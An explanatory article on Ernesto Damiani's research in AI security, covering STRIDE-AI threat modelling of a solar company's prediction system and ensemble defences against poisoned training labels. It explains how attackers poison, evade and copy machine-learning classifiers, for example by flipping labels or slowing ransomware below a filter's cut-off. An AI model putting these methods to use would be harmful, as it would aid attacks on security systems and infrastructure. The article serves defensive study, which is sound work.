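# Ernesto Damiani on AI security, adversarial machine learning and cyber-physical systems

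## Damiani's work and the two sides of AI security

Ernesto Damiani is a computer scientist at the University of Milan who works on the overlap between computer security and machine learning, the practice of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Some of his research uses machine learning to find attacks on computer networks, and some protects machine-learning systems from tampering. Much of the work in both areas concerns cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment such as a power plant, a drone or a vehicle.

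### Posts in Milan and Abu Dhabi

The University of Milan's staff page, *Damiani Ernesto*, lists Damiani as a full professor of informatics and a coordinator of doctoral programmes, with teaching in the 2025/26 academic year. He also leads the university's SESAR Lab, a research lab named for secure service-oriented architectures (software built from separate services that call one another over a network). The lab's biography, *Ernesto Damiani*, also lists a policy role as rapporteur of the working group on AI cybersecurity at ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

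Damiani has also worked at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, which set up its Center for Cyber-Physical Systems (C2PS) in July 2018 with him as founding director. The founding message on the university's *Center for Cyber-Physical Systems* page lists four areas of work: edge and cloud computing with blockchain, mobile networks, data analytics with applied AI, and cybersecurity with privacy. He later also served as dean of the university's College of Computing and Mathematical Sciences.

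Online profiles of Damiani, such as the World Policy Conference's *Ernesto Damiani*, list these posts as current, but several have passed to other people. Khalifa University's *Advanced Intelligent Systems Center*, under Jamal Bentahar, has succeeded C2PS, and the university now lists Sami Muhaidat as the college's acting dean. Damiani was also president of the National Interuniversity Consortium for Informatics (CINI), which brings together 54 Italian public universities. Its assembly elected Stefano Russo president on September 11, 2025, according to the University of Naples Federico II's *Professor Stefano Russo is the new president of the National Interuniversity Consortium*. Damiani certainly holds the Milan professorship, but it is unclear whether he keeps some other position at Khalifa.

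### Training a classifier, and attacking it

A malware filter is a convenient example of the kind of system at stake. It is a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into classes, here harmless programs and malicious ones. Its makers collect a large number of programs, run each on an isolated machine and record measurements of what the program does, which engineers call features. Analysts attach the correct answer, or label, to each program. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to bring the model's answers as close to the labels as it can. Write x_i for the features of program i, y_i for its label and f_θ for the model with parameters θ. Training looks for the θ that makes the average penalty

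(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

as small as possible over the n examples, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. After that the makers fix θ and ship the filter, which applies f_θ to programs that were never in the training set.

A simplified example of this has one feature and ten programs. The feature is the number of files a program rewrites per minute, which is useful because ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, rewrites many. Five harmless programs rewrite 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 files a minute, and five malicious ones rewrite 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40. The training rule sets a cut-off at 12.5, halfway between the highest harmless rate and the lowest malicious one, and the filter blocks every program above it.

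In a poisoning attack, an attacker with access to the training data corrupts the filter before anyone uses it. The simplest form is label flipping, which changes the labels but not the programs. Here the attacker relabels two malware programs, which rewrite 20 and 25 files a minute, as harmless. The same training rule then puts the cut-off at 27.5, and new ransomware that rewrites 22 files a minute gets through. The poisoned filter still classifies all ten training examples correctly according to their labels, so a developer who tests it on that data will see a perfect score.

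An attacker does not need access to the labels. Suppose the filter's makers accept samples from the public, and an attacker submits a batch of harmless utilities that rewrite 18 files a minute. Analysts label them correctly, the cut-off rises to 19, and the filter misses malware that rewrites 15. The attacker can also act after training begins. In federated learning, many computers train on their own data and send only parameter updates to a central server, so whoever controls one of those computers can send corrupted updates during training. Security firms also retrain their filters as new malware appears, which gives attackers another opportunity each time.

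Real filters use hundreds or thousands of features, and two bad labels among a million would rarely do much damage. Researchers have to measure how much a given share of altered examples harms a real model. Damiani and his colleagues have done so for defences that train several models on separate portions of the data and combine their predictions by vote.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input and leaves the model unchanged. With the cut-off at its untampered value of 12.5, an attacker whose ransomware rewrites 20 files a minute can slow it to 12, and the filter lets it pass. Encrypting 10,000 files then takes almost 14 hours instead of a little over 8, which gives the victim longer to notice. In general, the attacker looks for an altered input x′ that the model classifies as harmless, on the condition that the program still does its work. That condition is the defender's best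 hope, because it is hard to evade a feature that malware cannot change without ceasing to be malware.

Shifting the cut-off has a wider effect than slowing down one piece of ransomware, because it helps every later attacker against every customer who installed the filter.

An attacker can also steal the model. Someone who can run programs past the toy filter and watch the result can copy it fairly well in five tries. If programs at 10 and 12 files a minute pass, and those at 13, 15 and 20 do not, the cut-off must lie between 12 and 13. Copying a real model takes far more queries, and the thief typically uses the answers to train a substitute. In either case, the thief can then test evasions in private, where the defender cannot notice failed attempts. The training data is also worth stealing, because it may include confidential programs from customers' machines and it shows an attacker which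 kinds of malware the makers have already studied.

### When the output moves equipment

A false alarm from the filter can do more harm on the computer that runs the pumps in a waterworks than on an office laptop. A laptop user can restore a harmless program that the filter quarantines, but in the waterworks that program may be the one that holds the pressure steady, and the pumps stop without it. An attacker who only wants to cause damage therefore doesn't need to get malware past the filter. Flipping the labels of the harmless programs at 4 and 5 files a minute would be enough. The cut-off would drop to 3.5, and the filter would cause an outage by blocking a pump controller that writes its readings to four files a minute.

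Errors are also harder to reverse. An analyst can release a quarantined file a day later, but nobody can undo a flood, and a control system may have to act within a fraction of a second, before anyone could review the decision. The system's output also affects its next input. Pump speed changes the pressure that the sensors report, so a wrong command can produce readings that lead to another wrong command. Because many models in cyber-physical systems take their inputs from sensors, an attacker can change those inputs without hacking anything, for example by pointing a heat gun at a thermometer.

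In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Science* (2019), a sponsored text in Times Higher Education, Khalifa University described plans at Damiani's centre to secure devices that are too small, or have too little power, to run conventional security protocols, including encryption. Such devices need another way to prove that their readings are their own. Without one, anyone who can imitate a sensor can feed false data to a model that relies on it. The centre proposed a general blockchain-based framework for trust among connected devices, and protocols designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

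### AI as a defence and AI as a target

The malware filter protects a computer, but people also attack the filter itself. Damiani's work treats these as separate problems. AI for security means using AI to detect, predict or respond to attacks on computer systems. Security of AI means protecting AI systems, their data and their outputs from attackers. The 2019 text from Khalifa already addressed the second problem, calling for safeguards to keep AI components from becoming "security holes themselves". That September, Damiani opened the centre's first symposium with a talk on open problems in AI and security.

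Damiani brought the two sides together in an article under his own name on Khalifa University's website, about a webinar on cybersecurity cooperation between Italy and the United Arab Emirates. The article is undated but almost certainly from 2021. He puts the cost of cyberattacks at 6 trillion US dollars "this year", the figure that the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures had forecast for 2021, and writes of the Covid-19 pandemic as current. He also describes presenting the work of Khalifa's Robotics and Intelligent Systems Institute. According to SESAR Lab's news page, he presented that institute at an Italian event streamed on February 16, 2021, which may have been the same occasion.

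Damiani argues for AI as a defence because existing protection schemes work well against known threats but struggle with unknown ones. A conventional scanner compares each program with signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks, and new malware has no signature yet. A trained filter can still catch it if it behaves enough like older malware. Damiani therefore writes that AI can help detect threats that are new or change quickly. He also suggests that it might identify likely attackers before anyone knows of them, but this is a much bigger claim, and the article gives no example.

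The support he offers is generally thin. He relays two figures from another speaker, Salvatore Fiorillo of the Dubai Electronic Security Center: 69 percent of chief executives believe they will need AI to respond to cyberattacks, and 80 percent of telecommunications executives expect to depend on it. Both figures measure expectations, not how many attacks a trained filter catches or how many false alarms it raises.

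In the short, more distinctive other half of the article, Damiani writes that AI can be "a double-edged sword" because attackers can target the algorithms too. To understand the new threats, users need a clearer picture of the life cycle behind machine-learning decisions and of how developers train the systems. The toy filter supports his point. Two finished filters, one with its cut-off at 12.5 and the other at 27.5, look alike to a customer, and both would come with a perfect score on their own training data. They differ in where their samples came from and who labelled them.

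Ordinary users may be limited in how far they can act on this advice. The buyer of a commercial filter cannot inspect the vendor's training data, and most would not know what to look for. Damiani does not say how much users need to understand. His advice is more useful to organisations that build models or buy them in bulk, which can demand records of where the data came from and test for tampering. His research is mostly for these organisations. STRIDE-AI, a method he developed with Lara Mauri, guides developers through the data and models they have to protect and the ways each can fail. In the article, he also mentions using distributed ledgers, such as blockchains, to protect machine-learning data.

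Three papers Damiani published in 2025 span the security of AI and the use of AI for security. *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, by Nicola Bena, Damiani and three others, concerns the first. *Forecasting Cyber Threats and Pertinent Mitigation Technologies*, which he wrote with Zaid Almahmoud and others, concerns the second. The third paper, with Mauri, involves both because the classifiers it studies are both a defence and a target. It concerns hardening them against polymorphic malware, which rewrites its own code from one copy to the next to escape recognition.

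### Trust in shared data

More recently, Damiani (2023) addressed a related problem at the World Policy Conference in Abu Dhabi on November 4, 2023, where he spoke about supply chains, shipping and airlines that cross many countries. Software now makes most of the routine decisions that keep these running through joint optimisation, in which the parties pool their data, an algorithm computes a plan, and everyone accepts the plan as binding. He gave the supply of medicines during the Covid-19 pandemic as an example. Planners can reach the vaccination rates they need if the parties share household sizes and what equipment is available.

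The arrangement depends on the parties trusting each other's data, and Damiani expected that trust to decline, particularly in the Gulf region. He predicted that joint models would become less accurate and degrade faster as the assumptions behind them stopped holding. He observed that the internet spread in the 1990s, when everyone trusted one another "or could pretend to", whereas AI has to spread without that advantage. He said he could show how to optimise without mutual trust, but did not explain how there.

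A port that understates its spare capacity to get a better place in the plan puts false data into a shared model, which then goes wrong just as it would if an intruder had done it. This is similar to poisoning, though Damiani did not make that connection and none of this work was about attackers. The port is arguably harder to defend against than an intruder, because it is a legitimate participant and no security system will flag its login. However, others can work out the port's motive and enforce its contract.

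His 2025 keynote for SIGAPP France, *Geospatial Predictive Services*, was about making predictions from geographical data such as satellite images and sensor readings. The abstract lists scale, measuring uncertainty and ethical deployment as the challenges, and does not mention attacks. The papers are a better guide to his views on AI security that year.

That holds for his career as a whole. The biography from SESAR Lab, citing the computer science index DBLP, lists 530 publications by January 2021, made up of 137 journal papers, 336 refereed conference papers and 57 books and chapters. They span all his work, including software services and data analytics, and the biography does not give a separate figure for AI security. His commentary on AI security is tiny by comparison, consisting of the webinar article, a few welcoming messages and talks, and some panel appearances, including one on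 the EU's AI Act in 2024. Each of the five latest papers that the University of Milan lists for him has a co-author as first author, so the experiments and their results are the work of teams. The general opinions in his commentary are his own, and he has given far less evidence for them.

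## Finding the threats to a solar power company's prediction system

Threat modelling means working out what in a system needs protection and how an attacker could damage it, before anyone attacks it. Many analysts use STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced at Microsoft. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action one took), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). The checklist suits ordinary software, which has no training data to poison, so Damiani and Lara Mauri of the University of Milan adapted it to machine learning. Their conference paper *STRIDE-AI* (2021) covers data, and their journal article *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022) extends the method to models and designs.

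Some of the groundwork came from ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), which describes 74 threats to AI systems and lists Damiani among the 15 members of the working group behind it. The University of Milan's repository lists all 15 as authors, under the title *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Challenges*, but neither record shows which parts Damiani wrote. STRIDE-AI uses the same five steps as the ENISA report. The analyst states the security properties the system should have, maps the system, identifies the assets, lists the threats to them, and checks whether known attacks would work. ENISA left most of the last step to later studies of particular systems, and Mauri and Damiani carried it out for a solar power company.

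### From assets to failures

Assets are the things made or used in building a model that need protection. Mauri and Damiani sort them into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts such as the hardware design. For each asset, the team performs a failure mode and effects analysis, a technique that began in the military and spread to aerospace, nuclear power and car making. A failure mode is one way an asset can fail. The asset's owner lists what it is supposed to do. The team notes which other assets it depends on, then looks for defects that would stop it from working and the causes and effects of each. Finally, security analysts match the failures to threats. Mauri and Damiani supply questions to help, such as what the asset must not do, what has gone wrong with it before, and what the customer would notice if it failed.

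Validation data, for instance, is a set of labelled examples that developers keep apart from the training set. They stop training when the model's error on this set starts to rise, because that suggests the model is memorising its training data. The asset's function is to give an unbiased signal of when to stop. Altering a single example may be enough to create a false rise in the error and end training too early, leaving a worse model. The analyst would record this as tampering and denial of service.

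The analysis covers accidents as well as attacks. Raw data can be unrepresentative because someone sampled it badly, or because a company published biased data hoping competitors would train on it. The failure is the same in both cases, so a team can find it without first imagining an attacker.

### Six properties and six threats

STRIDE treats each threat as the violation of one security property. Mauri and Damiani kept the pairs and rewrote the properties for machine learning.

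| Property | Meaning for a machine-learning model | STRIDE threat |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | An output verifiably came from the model | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised parties cannot change or add to information at any stage of the model's life | Tampering |
| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | Using the model reveals only its input and output | Information disclosure |
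| Availability | The model computes useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorization | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive outputs | Elevation of privilege |

The definition of availability changes the most. In ordinary software, denial of service usually means the system is overloaded or down. Under the new definition, a model that runs perfectly but returns noise is also unavailable. An attacker can achieve this by adding random examples to the training set until no model can learn anything useful from it.

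They also define confidentiality more formally. Let f be a training set, e one of its entries and F the model trained on f. Let F′ be a second model trained on f − {e} + {r}, where r is a random entry that replaces e. The training set is confidential if, for every entry e, an observer learns no more about e from watching F than from watching F′.

The toy malware filter fails this test. An observer who knows that its cut-off of 12.5 is a midpoint, and that the highest harmless rate is 5, can work out that the training set contains a malicious program at 2 × 12.5 − 5 = 20 files a minute. If a malicious program at 32 replaces that one, the cut-off moves to 15, and the observer can no longer infer a program at 20. The definition draws on differential privacy, Cynthia Dwork's mathematical standard for limiting what a computation reveals about any one record. But few useful models would meet the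 definition if it were taken literally, because it allows no leak at all, while differential privacy allows a small, measured one.

### From the solar plant to the model

Lightsource is a large European renewable energy provider and a partner in TOREADOR, an EU-funded research project. It wanted to predict equipment failures before they caused power cuts, and to manage the flow of power with less waste. Sensors at its solar plants measure quantities such as voltage, current and frequency. A data logger card at each site signs the readings and sends them to Lightsource, which forwards them to the external TOREADOR platform. The platform trains a model on past data and uses it to make predictions from new readings. Lightsource employees see the predictions on a dashboard and decide which components to service.

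In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Mauri and Damiani list nine assets in this system and the threats to each, for a total of 26 asset-threat pairs. They work through one asset in detail, the stream of training data, and in 2022 they did the same for the trained model.

The training data consists of labelled examples, which need authenticity and integrity, so the threats are spoofing and tampering. In a spoofing attack, someone poses as Lightsource to the platform, or as the platform to Lightsource. The platform supports two-factor authentication, but if Lightsource's staff log in with only a username and password, a phishing email might be enough to let an attacker in.

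For tampering, the analyst draws a threat tree, a diagram that breaks an attack into the different ways of carrying it out. One branch is injecting false examples and another is flipping the labels of real ones. Signatures help only against the first. Suppose a logger records 612 volts at two o'clock and signs that reading with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and an attacker who invents a reading or changes 612 to 580 cannot produce a valid one. Lightsource then adds a label, for example that the component failed within a week. An attacker inside Lightsource's system can change "failed" to "healthy" without touching the reading. The signature remains valid because the logger signed only the reading, and the model learns to treat the signs of a coming failure as normal.

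Mauri and Damiani therefore delete the injection branch and keep label flipping. Later in the same case they say only that injection takes more effort than flipping, which is the better description. Deleting the branch assumes that the platform checks every signature and that earlier processing leaves the signed readings intact, but they describe no such check. An attacker might also resend old readings with valid signatures, unless the logger also signs the time. Heating a sensor would produce a false reading with a genuine signature.

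The attack on the trained model needs no false data. Someone with remote access to the platform forces the model to run on the ordinary processor instead of the graphics processor (GPU), the fast chip that normally does its calculations. In Mauri and Damiani's example, this doubles the time per prediction, so the predictions are out of date when they arrive.

How much this matters depends on how much time the system has to spare, and they give no timings. If a batch of readings arrives every hour and takes 40 minutes to process, an attack that raises that to 80 minutes would put the model another 20 minutes behind every hour. After a day it would have an eight-hour backlog, and a component could fail before its warning appeared. But if a batch takes one second, doubling that to two would make no difference to a maintenance crew.

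### Scoring the threats

Mauri and Damiani rank the threats with DREAD, an older companion to STRIDE. The analyst scores each threat from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility (how reliably the attack works), exploitability (how easy it is to carry out), affected users and discoverability (how likely attackers are to find the weakness). The threat's rating is the average of these five scores.

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
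|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data spoofing | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Data tampering | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Model tampering | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |

Data tampering scores (7 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 5) / 5 = 22 / 5 = 4.4. All three threats count as medium risk. The ranking is fragile, because two more points anywhere in the spoofing row would tie spoofing with data tampering. The top rating, for the model, also has the least support, because Mauri and Damiani discuss the considerations behind only the two data ratings.

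Mauri and Damiani warn that DREAD can give inconsistent results because the ratings are subjective, and that experts no longer recommend relying on it alone. They use it only for a quick first assessment. To support the warning, they cite *On inter-Rater reliability of information security experts* (2017), in which Abdulhadi Shoufan and Damiani asked 20 security experts to assess 45 scenarios of drones exchanging data with the ground. Agreement was only 13.8 to 20.1 percent on Fleiss' kappa, a statistic on which chance alone would give zero. Fourteen of the experts had a bias towards one particular rating, and the other six agreed with each other more. Using more than ten experts did not make the results more reliable. The experts rated needs for confidentiality, integrity and availability, not DREAD categories, so the numbers do not apply directly to DREAD. The study is still a good reason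 to use several raters, but Mauri and Damiani do not say how many people scored the Lightsource threats.

Khalifa University's *STRIDE AI*, a set of undated lecture slides, happens to rate a threat very close to the spoofing threat, in which an attacker substitutes training data on its way to the platform. Its scores are 3, 2, 4, 2 and 5, for an average of 3.2, compared with 4.0 for the spoofing threat. Damage gets only 3 out of 10, although the slide describes the potential damage as high. The slides also define discoverability as the chance that an attacker knows of the weakness, but justify the score by how hard it is for the defender to discover the substitution by testing the model.

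### How far one case goes

The Lightsource case illustrates STRIDE-AI but doesn't test it. Mauri and Damiani chose the assets, found the threats and assigned the scores themselves, and label flipping was already a familiar attack. A real test would give the same design to two groups of analysts, one using ordinary STRIDE and the other STRIDE-AI, and compare how many genuine threats each group found. Mauri and Damiani don't report such a comparison, or say whether Lightsource changed its system afterwards.

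Two analysts using the method might also get different lists. In the 2021 appendix, Lightsource's model parameters need integrity and non-repudiation, but in the general table of 2022, parameters need confidentiality, availability and authorization instead. None of the nine assets in the 2021 list needs confidentiality, yet Khalifa University's slides give the theft of training data by eavesdropping as an example threat.

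The case does clearly show the value of tracing the data through the system. Lightsource could learn from a list of known attacks that label flipping exists, but it took a map of the system to see that the labels are added after the data is signed, so the company's existing protection doesn't cover them.

### Assets first or attacks first

Microsoft's own early guidance, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), is organised by type of attack. It describes each type with its defences, its closest equivalent in ordinary software and, in most cases, a severity. It calls data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning and tells reviewers to assume that both the training data and its provider are compromised. Its questions for reviewers include how a team would know that its data had been poisoned, and whether it could trace a bad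 record to where it entered. Those questions could well have led Lightsource to its labels too. The guidance also suggests remedies, such as daily checks for shifts in the training data, whereas STRIDE-AI mostly just identifies threats.

Mauri and Damiani object that Microsoft does not define the security properties, but their alternative, STRIDE-AI, still depends on what the analyst knows about attacks. Adam Shostack, who wrote a standard textbook on threat modelling, discussed Microsoft's documents in 2020 on his blog, Shostack + Friends. He wrote that he would not generally expect a STRIDE analysis to uncover perturbation attacks, in which small changes to an input fool the model, unless the analysts had special training. STRIDE-AI's tables of known attacks provide some of that training, but they only cover attacks up to 2022.

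MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a more current catalogue, ATLAS, of attackers' techniques and case studies of attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report a move to monthly releases, more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. Mauri and Damiani's description of catalogues of this type as static is therefore no longer a fair criticism of ATLAS. It makes sense to use the two together, with STRIDE-AI to find what needs protecting and ATLAS to check what attackers can currently do to it.

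Starting from assets has become more common. In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel argue for it for AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* also tells teams to start with assets, such as users' trust and the integrity of an agent's instructions, rather than attacks. It advises ranking threats by impact alone, because a rare failure can still happen thousands of times a day in a system with enough users. That rule would change Lightsource's ranking by moving data tampering, with a damage score of 7, ahead of model tampering, with a score of 6, which seems right for a system whose main danger is a missed failure.

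### Later use and criticism

Khalifa University's record for *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* lists 34 Scopus citations. Recent papers mostly mention the method as background. *Graph of Effort* (2025) describes it as an extension of STRIDE for AI systems already in use. *ASTRIDE* (2025) cites it, then adds a seventh category for attacks on AI agents and automates the analysis from system diagrams. These citations suggest that researchers know the method but don't show whether companies use it.

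Ullah, Haleem and Ullah (2025), in *OntoSecAI*, criticise STRIDE-AI most directly, calling it manual, static, limited in scope and lacking in integrated assessment. They are right that it is manual, and the work grows quickly, since nine assets produced 26 pairs. *TRACE* (2026) identifies the same problem, "threat explosion", in ordinary STRIDE. Ullah and colleagues' criticism of the assessment is weaker, because their own comparison table lists STRIDE-AI as having at least some risk assessment. Their alternative automates the work with 30 rules and a structured database of threats, and they tried it on ten case studies. They acknowledge that keeping such a database up to date is difficult, so new attacks remain a problem even with automation.

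*STRIDE-AI* (2026) is a different framework with the same name as this method, and readers can tell the two apart by their authors. The 2026 framework covers generative AI and treats jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get around a model's restrictions, as a form of elevation of privilege.

### A ledger for training data

Mauri and Damiani accept that finding threats is of little use without guidance on how to stop them, and they write that no framework of security controls existed specifically for machine learning. *AegisShield* (2025) lists the same gap as the method's limitation. Mauri and Damiani propose a distributed ledger as the solution. This is a shared record, such as a blockchain, of which several parties keep copies. Each block of entries contains a hash, a short value computed from the block before it. If someone changes an old entry, the hash of its block no longer matches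 the one stored in the next block, and the altered copy differs from the others.

Mauri and Damiani argue that ledgers "can provide a complete security control framework for ML". In his webinar article, Damiani describes the work as matching threats with ledger features to guarantee the security of machine-learning data. Both papers raise the idea only at the end, without a design for Lightsource or an experiment. They refer instead to earlier work that Damiani co-wrote on trust in federated learning and in the contents of ledgers.

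The proposal would protect Lightsource's labels only once they are in the ledger. Suppose the company records a hash of every reading together with its label, and the platform checks each example against the ledger before training. If an attacker flips a label between those two steps, the hashes no longer match and the platform can reject the example. But if the attacker flips the label before Lightsource records it, the hashes match and the platform accepts the false label. The same happens when an employee enters the wrong label by mistake. The ledger can help investigators find out who entered the label and when, but it cannot show whether the component really failed.

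"Complete" is also too strong for the other properties. Copying data to more parties does not protect confidentiality, so Lightsource would want to share only hashes. A ledger also cannot prevent someone from turning off the graphics processor, although timestamps on the predictions would reveal the delay.

Lightsource could sign each reading and its label together, so that the platform could detect any change made on the way. This is simpler than a ledger, which is worth the extra trouble mainly when the parties do not trust each other, for example if the platform suspected Lightsource of rewriting old labels in a dispute over a missed failure.

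Neither control ensures that labels are true, so Lightsource could also compare a sample of its labels with repair records that the labelling staff cannot edit. Some false labels would probably still get through, so the model also has to tolerate them. Damiani and his colleagues have measured how well ensembles tolerate false labels.

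## Defending models against poisoned training data

Training several models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote can limit the damage from false labels, because each false label affects only one model. Damiani has co-written three papers that test this defence against flipped labels, and they differ mainly in how they divide the data.

Two of the three credit a grant from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. TII also funds PALM, a Khalifa University project on poisoning and evasion attacks, according to *Visiting at Khalifa University*, a page by Nicola Bena of Milan, who worked on the project there in early 2023. The university lists Chan Yeob Yeun as PALM's principal investigator and Damiani and Hussam Al Hamadi as co-investigators. Miguel Angel Ramirez, a graduate researcher on the team, was first author of *Poisoning attacks and defenses on artificial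 intelligence* (2022), a survey that Damiani co-wrote. Ramirez also worked on *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration* (2022), about classifiers that detect data theft from phones.

### Dividing the data by hash

In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022), Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues applied the idea to random forests. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each of which classifies an example by testing its features in sequence. Their ensemble adds a second vote, among 3 to 21 forests.

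A program divides the data by first joining each example's feature values into a string, so that 0, 10, 15, 0 and 1 become 0101501. It hashes the string and divides the hash by the number of forests, and the remainder determines the example's group. Each forest then draws examples from every group in turn, so the forests' training sets are about the same size and have no examples in common.

The team tested this on four two-class datasets: Android apps (malware or harmless), emails (spam or not), molecules (musk or not) and eye scans (with or without signs of diabetic disease). The training sets ranged from 864 scans to 11,607 apps. The imagined attacker knows nothing about the model and alters 10 to 35 percent of the training examples at random, by either flipping labels or changing feature values. The results are averages over five runs.

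With 35 percent of the labels flipped, a single forest's accuracy on the Android data fell from 98.8 to 76.3 percent, a loss of 22.6 points. An ensemble of 21 forests lost 0.9 points. On the spam data, the ensemble eliminated a loss of 17.4 points. It helped less on the two smallest datasets, cutting the loss from 22.4 to 6.8 points for molecules and from 17.6 to 9.3 points for eye scans.

A single forest lost only 0.4 points on average when feature values were set to zero, replaced with values typical of the other class or made impossible. The ensemble therefore had almost no loss to prevent, and Anisetti and colleagues call it redundant against these attacks.

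### The price in accuracy

The losses in accuracy are measured against each model's own accuracy on clean data. This makes the ensemble look better than it is, because an ensemble that starts with low accuracy has less to lose. The paper also reports the accuracies on the spam data, which give a fairer comparison.

| Spam labels flipped | 1 forest | 3 forests | 21 forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 93.4% | 90.1% |
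| 10% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| 20% | 88.8% | 91.8% | 90.9% |
| 35% | 77.5% | 83.8% | 90.2% |

Flipping 10 percent of the labels lowers the single forest's accuracy by 3.2 points and raises that of the 21-forest ensemble by 0.4, but the single forest is still more accurate. The large ensemble overtakes it only at 15 percent. Three forests do better than either at 10 percent, so a company that expects few false labels is better off with a small ensemble or none. Ten percent is 290 emails, and the team tested no rates between zero and 10 percent, although many real attacks would probably fall in that range.

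The ensemble loses accuracy because each of the 21 forests learns from only about 138 of the 2,901 training emails. On the Android data, each forest gets about 553 apps, and the ensemble loses only 1.7 points on clean data and already beats the single forest at 10 percent poisoning. The defence therefore suits large datasets much better than small ones.

Computing power is a minor concern. In the worst case on the Android data, the ensemble raised processor time from about 25 to 45 seconds and memory use from about 1 to 3.75 gigabytes.

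### Why voting helps

Anisetti and colleagues suggest that an ensemble works because each model trains on a smaller fraction of poisoned examples, but this cannot be the reason when labels are flipped at random. If 35 percent of 2,901 emails have false labels and the emails are split among 21 forests, each forest gets about 138 emails, of which about 48, still 35 percent, are expected to be mislabeled. Each forest is as badly poisoned as a single forest trained on all the emails and has less data to learn from, so the benefit has to come from combining the forests.

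Suppose a new email closely resembles one training email that has a false label. In a standard random forest, each tree trains on a random draw that includes about 63 percent of the examples, so most trees would train on the false label and could outvote the rest. In the ensemble, only one of the 21 forests trains on that email. The other 20 rely on the most similar emails in their own training sets, and about 65 percent of those have true labels.

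Voting then cancels many of the remaining errors. If each of 21 forests were right 75 percent of the time and they erred independently, the majority would be right 99.4 percent of the time. Real forests misclassify some of the same emails, so they gain less from voting. On this account, the small training sets reduce accuracy on clean data but stop any one label from dominating.

This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The obvious test is to train a single forest, giving each tree a small random sample. If that forest did as well as the ensemble, hashing would be unnecessary. The team left tuning the forests' settings to future work.

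Separate training sets also come with a mathematical guarantee, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021. Suppose 16 of the 21 forests call an email spam and 5 call it harmless. Flipping one label changes one forest's training set, and so at most one vote. Five flips could bring the count to 11–10, which is still spam, and it would take a sixth to reverse the result. In general, if the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result survives any

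⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋

flips, where the brackets mean rounding down.

An attacker would need at least six flips, and might need many more. But the guarantee does not cover the 1,015 flips in the experiment, so it cannot explain why the ensemble withstood them. It also holds only if flipping a label does not change how the data is divided. That is true in the paper's example, where the hash uses only the features. Changing a feature could move an example to another group and shift the order in which the forests draw, which might alter several training sets at once.

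### Spreading out the risky examples

Most attackers would choose which labels to flip instead of flipping them at random. In *Robust ML model ensembles via risk-driven anti-clustering of training data*, Mauri, Apolloni and Damiani (2023) assume an attacker who has the training data but doesn't know which model will learn from it. This attacker targets examples near the boundary between the classes, where a false label does the most harm.

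The defender can look for the same examples with a support vector machine, a model that places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side, called support vectors. In the toy malware filter, these are the programs that rewrite 5 and 20 files a minute, on either side of the cut-off. The defender gives them the highest risk score, removes them and fits the boundary again. The next support vectors are the programs at 4 and 25, then those at 3 and 30. After ten rounds, all remaining programs get the lowest score.

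The defender then divides the data by anti-clustering, which puts similar examples into different groups. The method measures the distance between every two examples and divides it by the higher of their risk scores, so the programs at 4 and 5, which are 1 apart, count as only 0.1 apart if the riskier one scores 10. A search procedure then swaps examples between groups to make the total distance within the groups as large as it can. This tends to put risky neighbours in different groups, so an attacker who flips one of them does not harm the model trained on the other's group.

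Mauri and colleagues trained small neural networks to tell handwritten ones from sevens, using 13,007 images in 15 groups. To poison the data, they relabelled ones as sevens. They compared anti-clustering with a single network and with a random split that behaves like hashing. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

| Labels flipped | Single network | Random split | Anti-clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
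| None | 99.6% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| 20% | 95.2% | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| 25% | 85.7% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| 30% | 57.3% | 59.1% | 53.6% |

Anti-clustering is clearly better at 10 and 20 percent. Its lead at 25 percent is small compared with the variation between runs, and at 30 percent the accuracy of every method collapses because the attacker flips labels in only one direction. The training set has about 6,700 ones, so flipping 30 percent of all labels (3,902) mislabels most of the ones as sevens. At 40 percent, accuracy drops to 47.5 percent, which is what a model would score by calling every image a seven. Voting can't correct this because most of the ones in every group are mislabeled.

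The share of the attacked class that is poisoned is therefore more informative than the share of the whole dataset. This matters for a company like Lightsource, whose labels are unsigned and whose equipment presumably fails rarely. If 1,000 of its 100,000 training examples preceded a failure, an attacker could relabel most of them as healthy by changing little more than 0.5 percent of the data.

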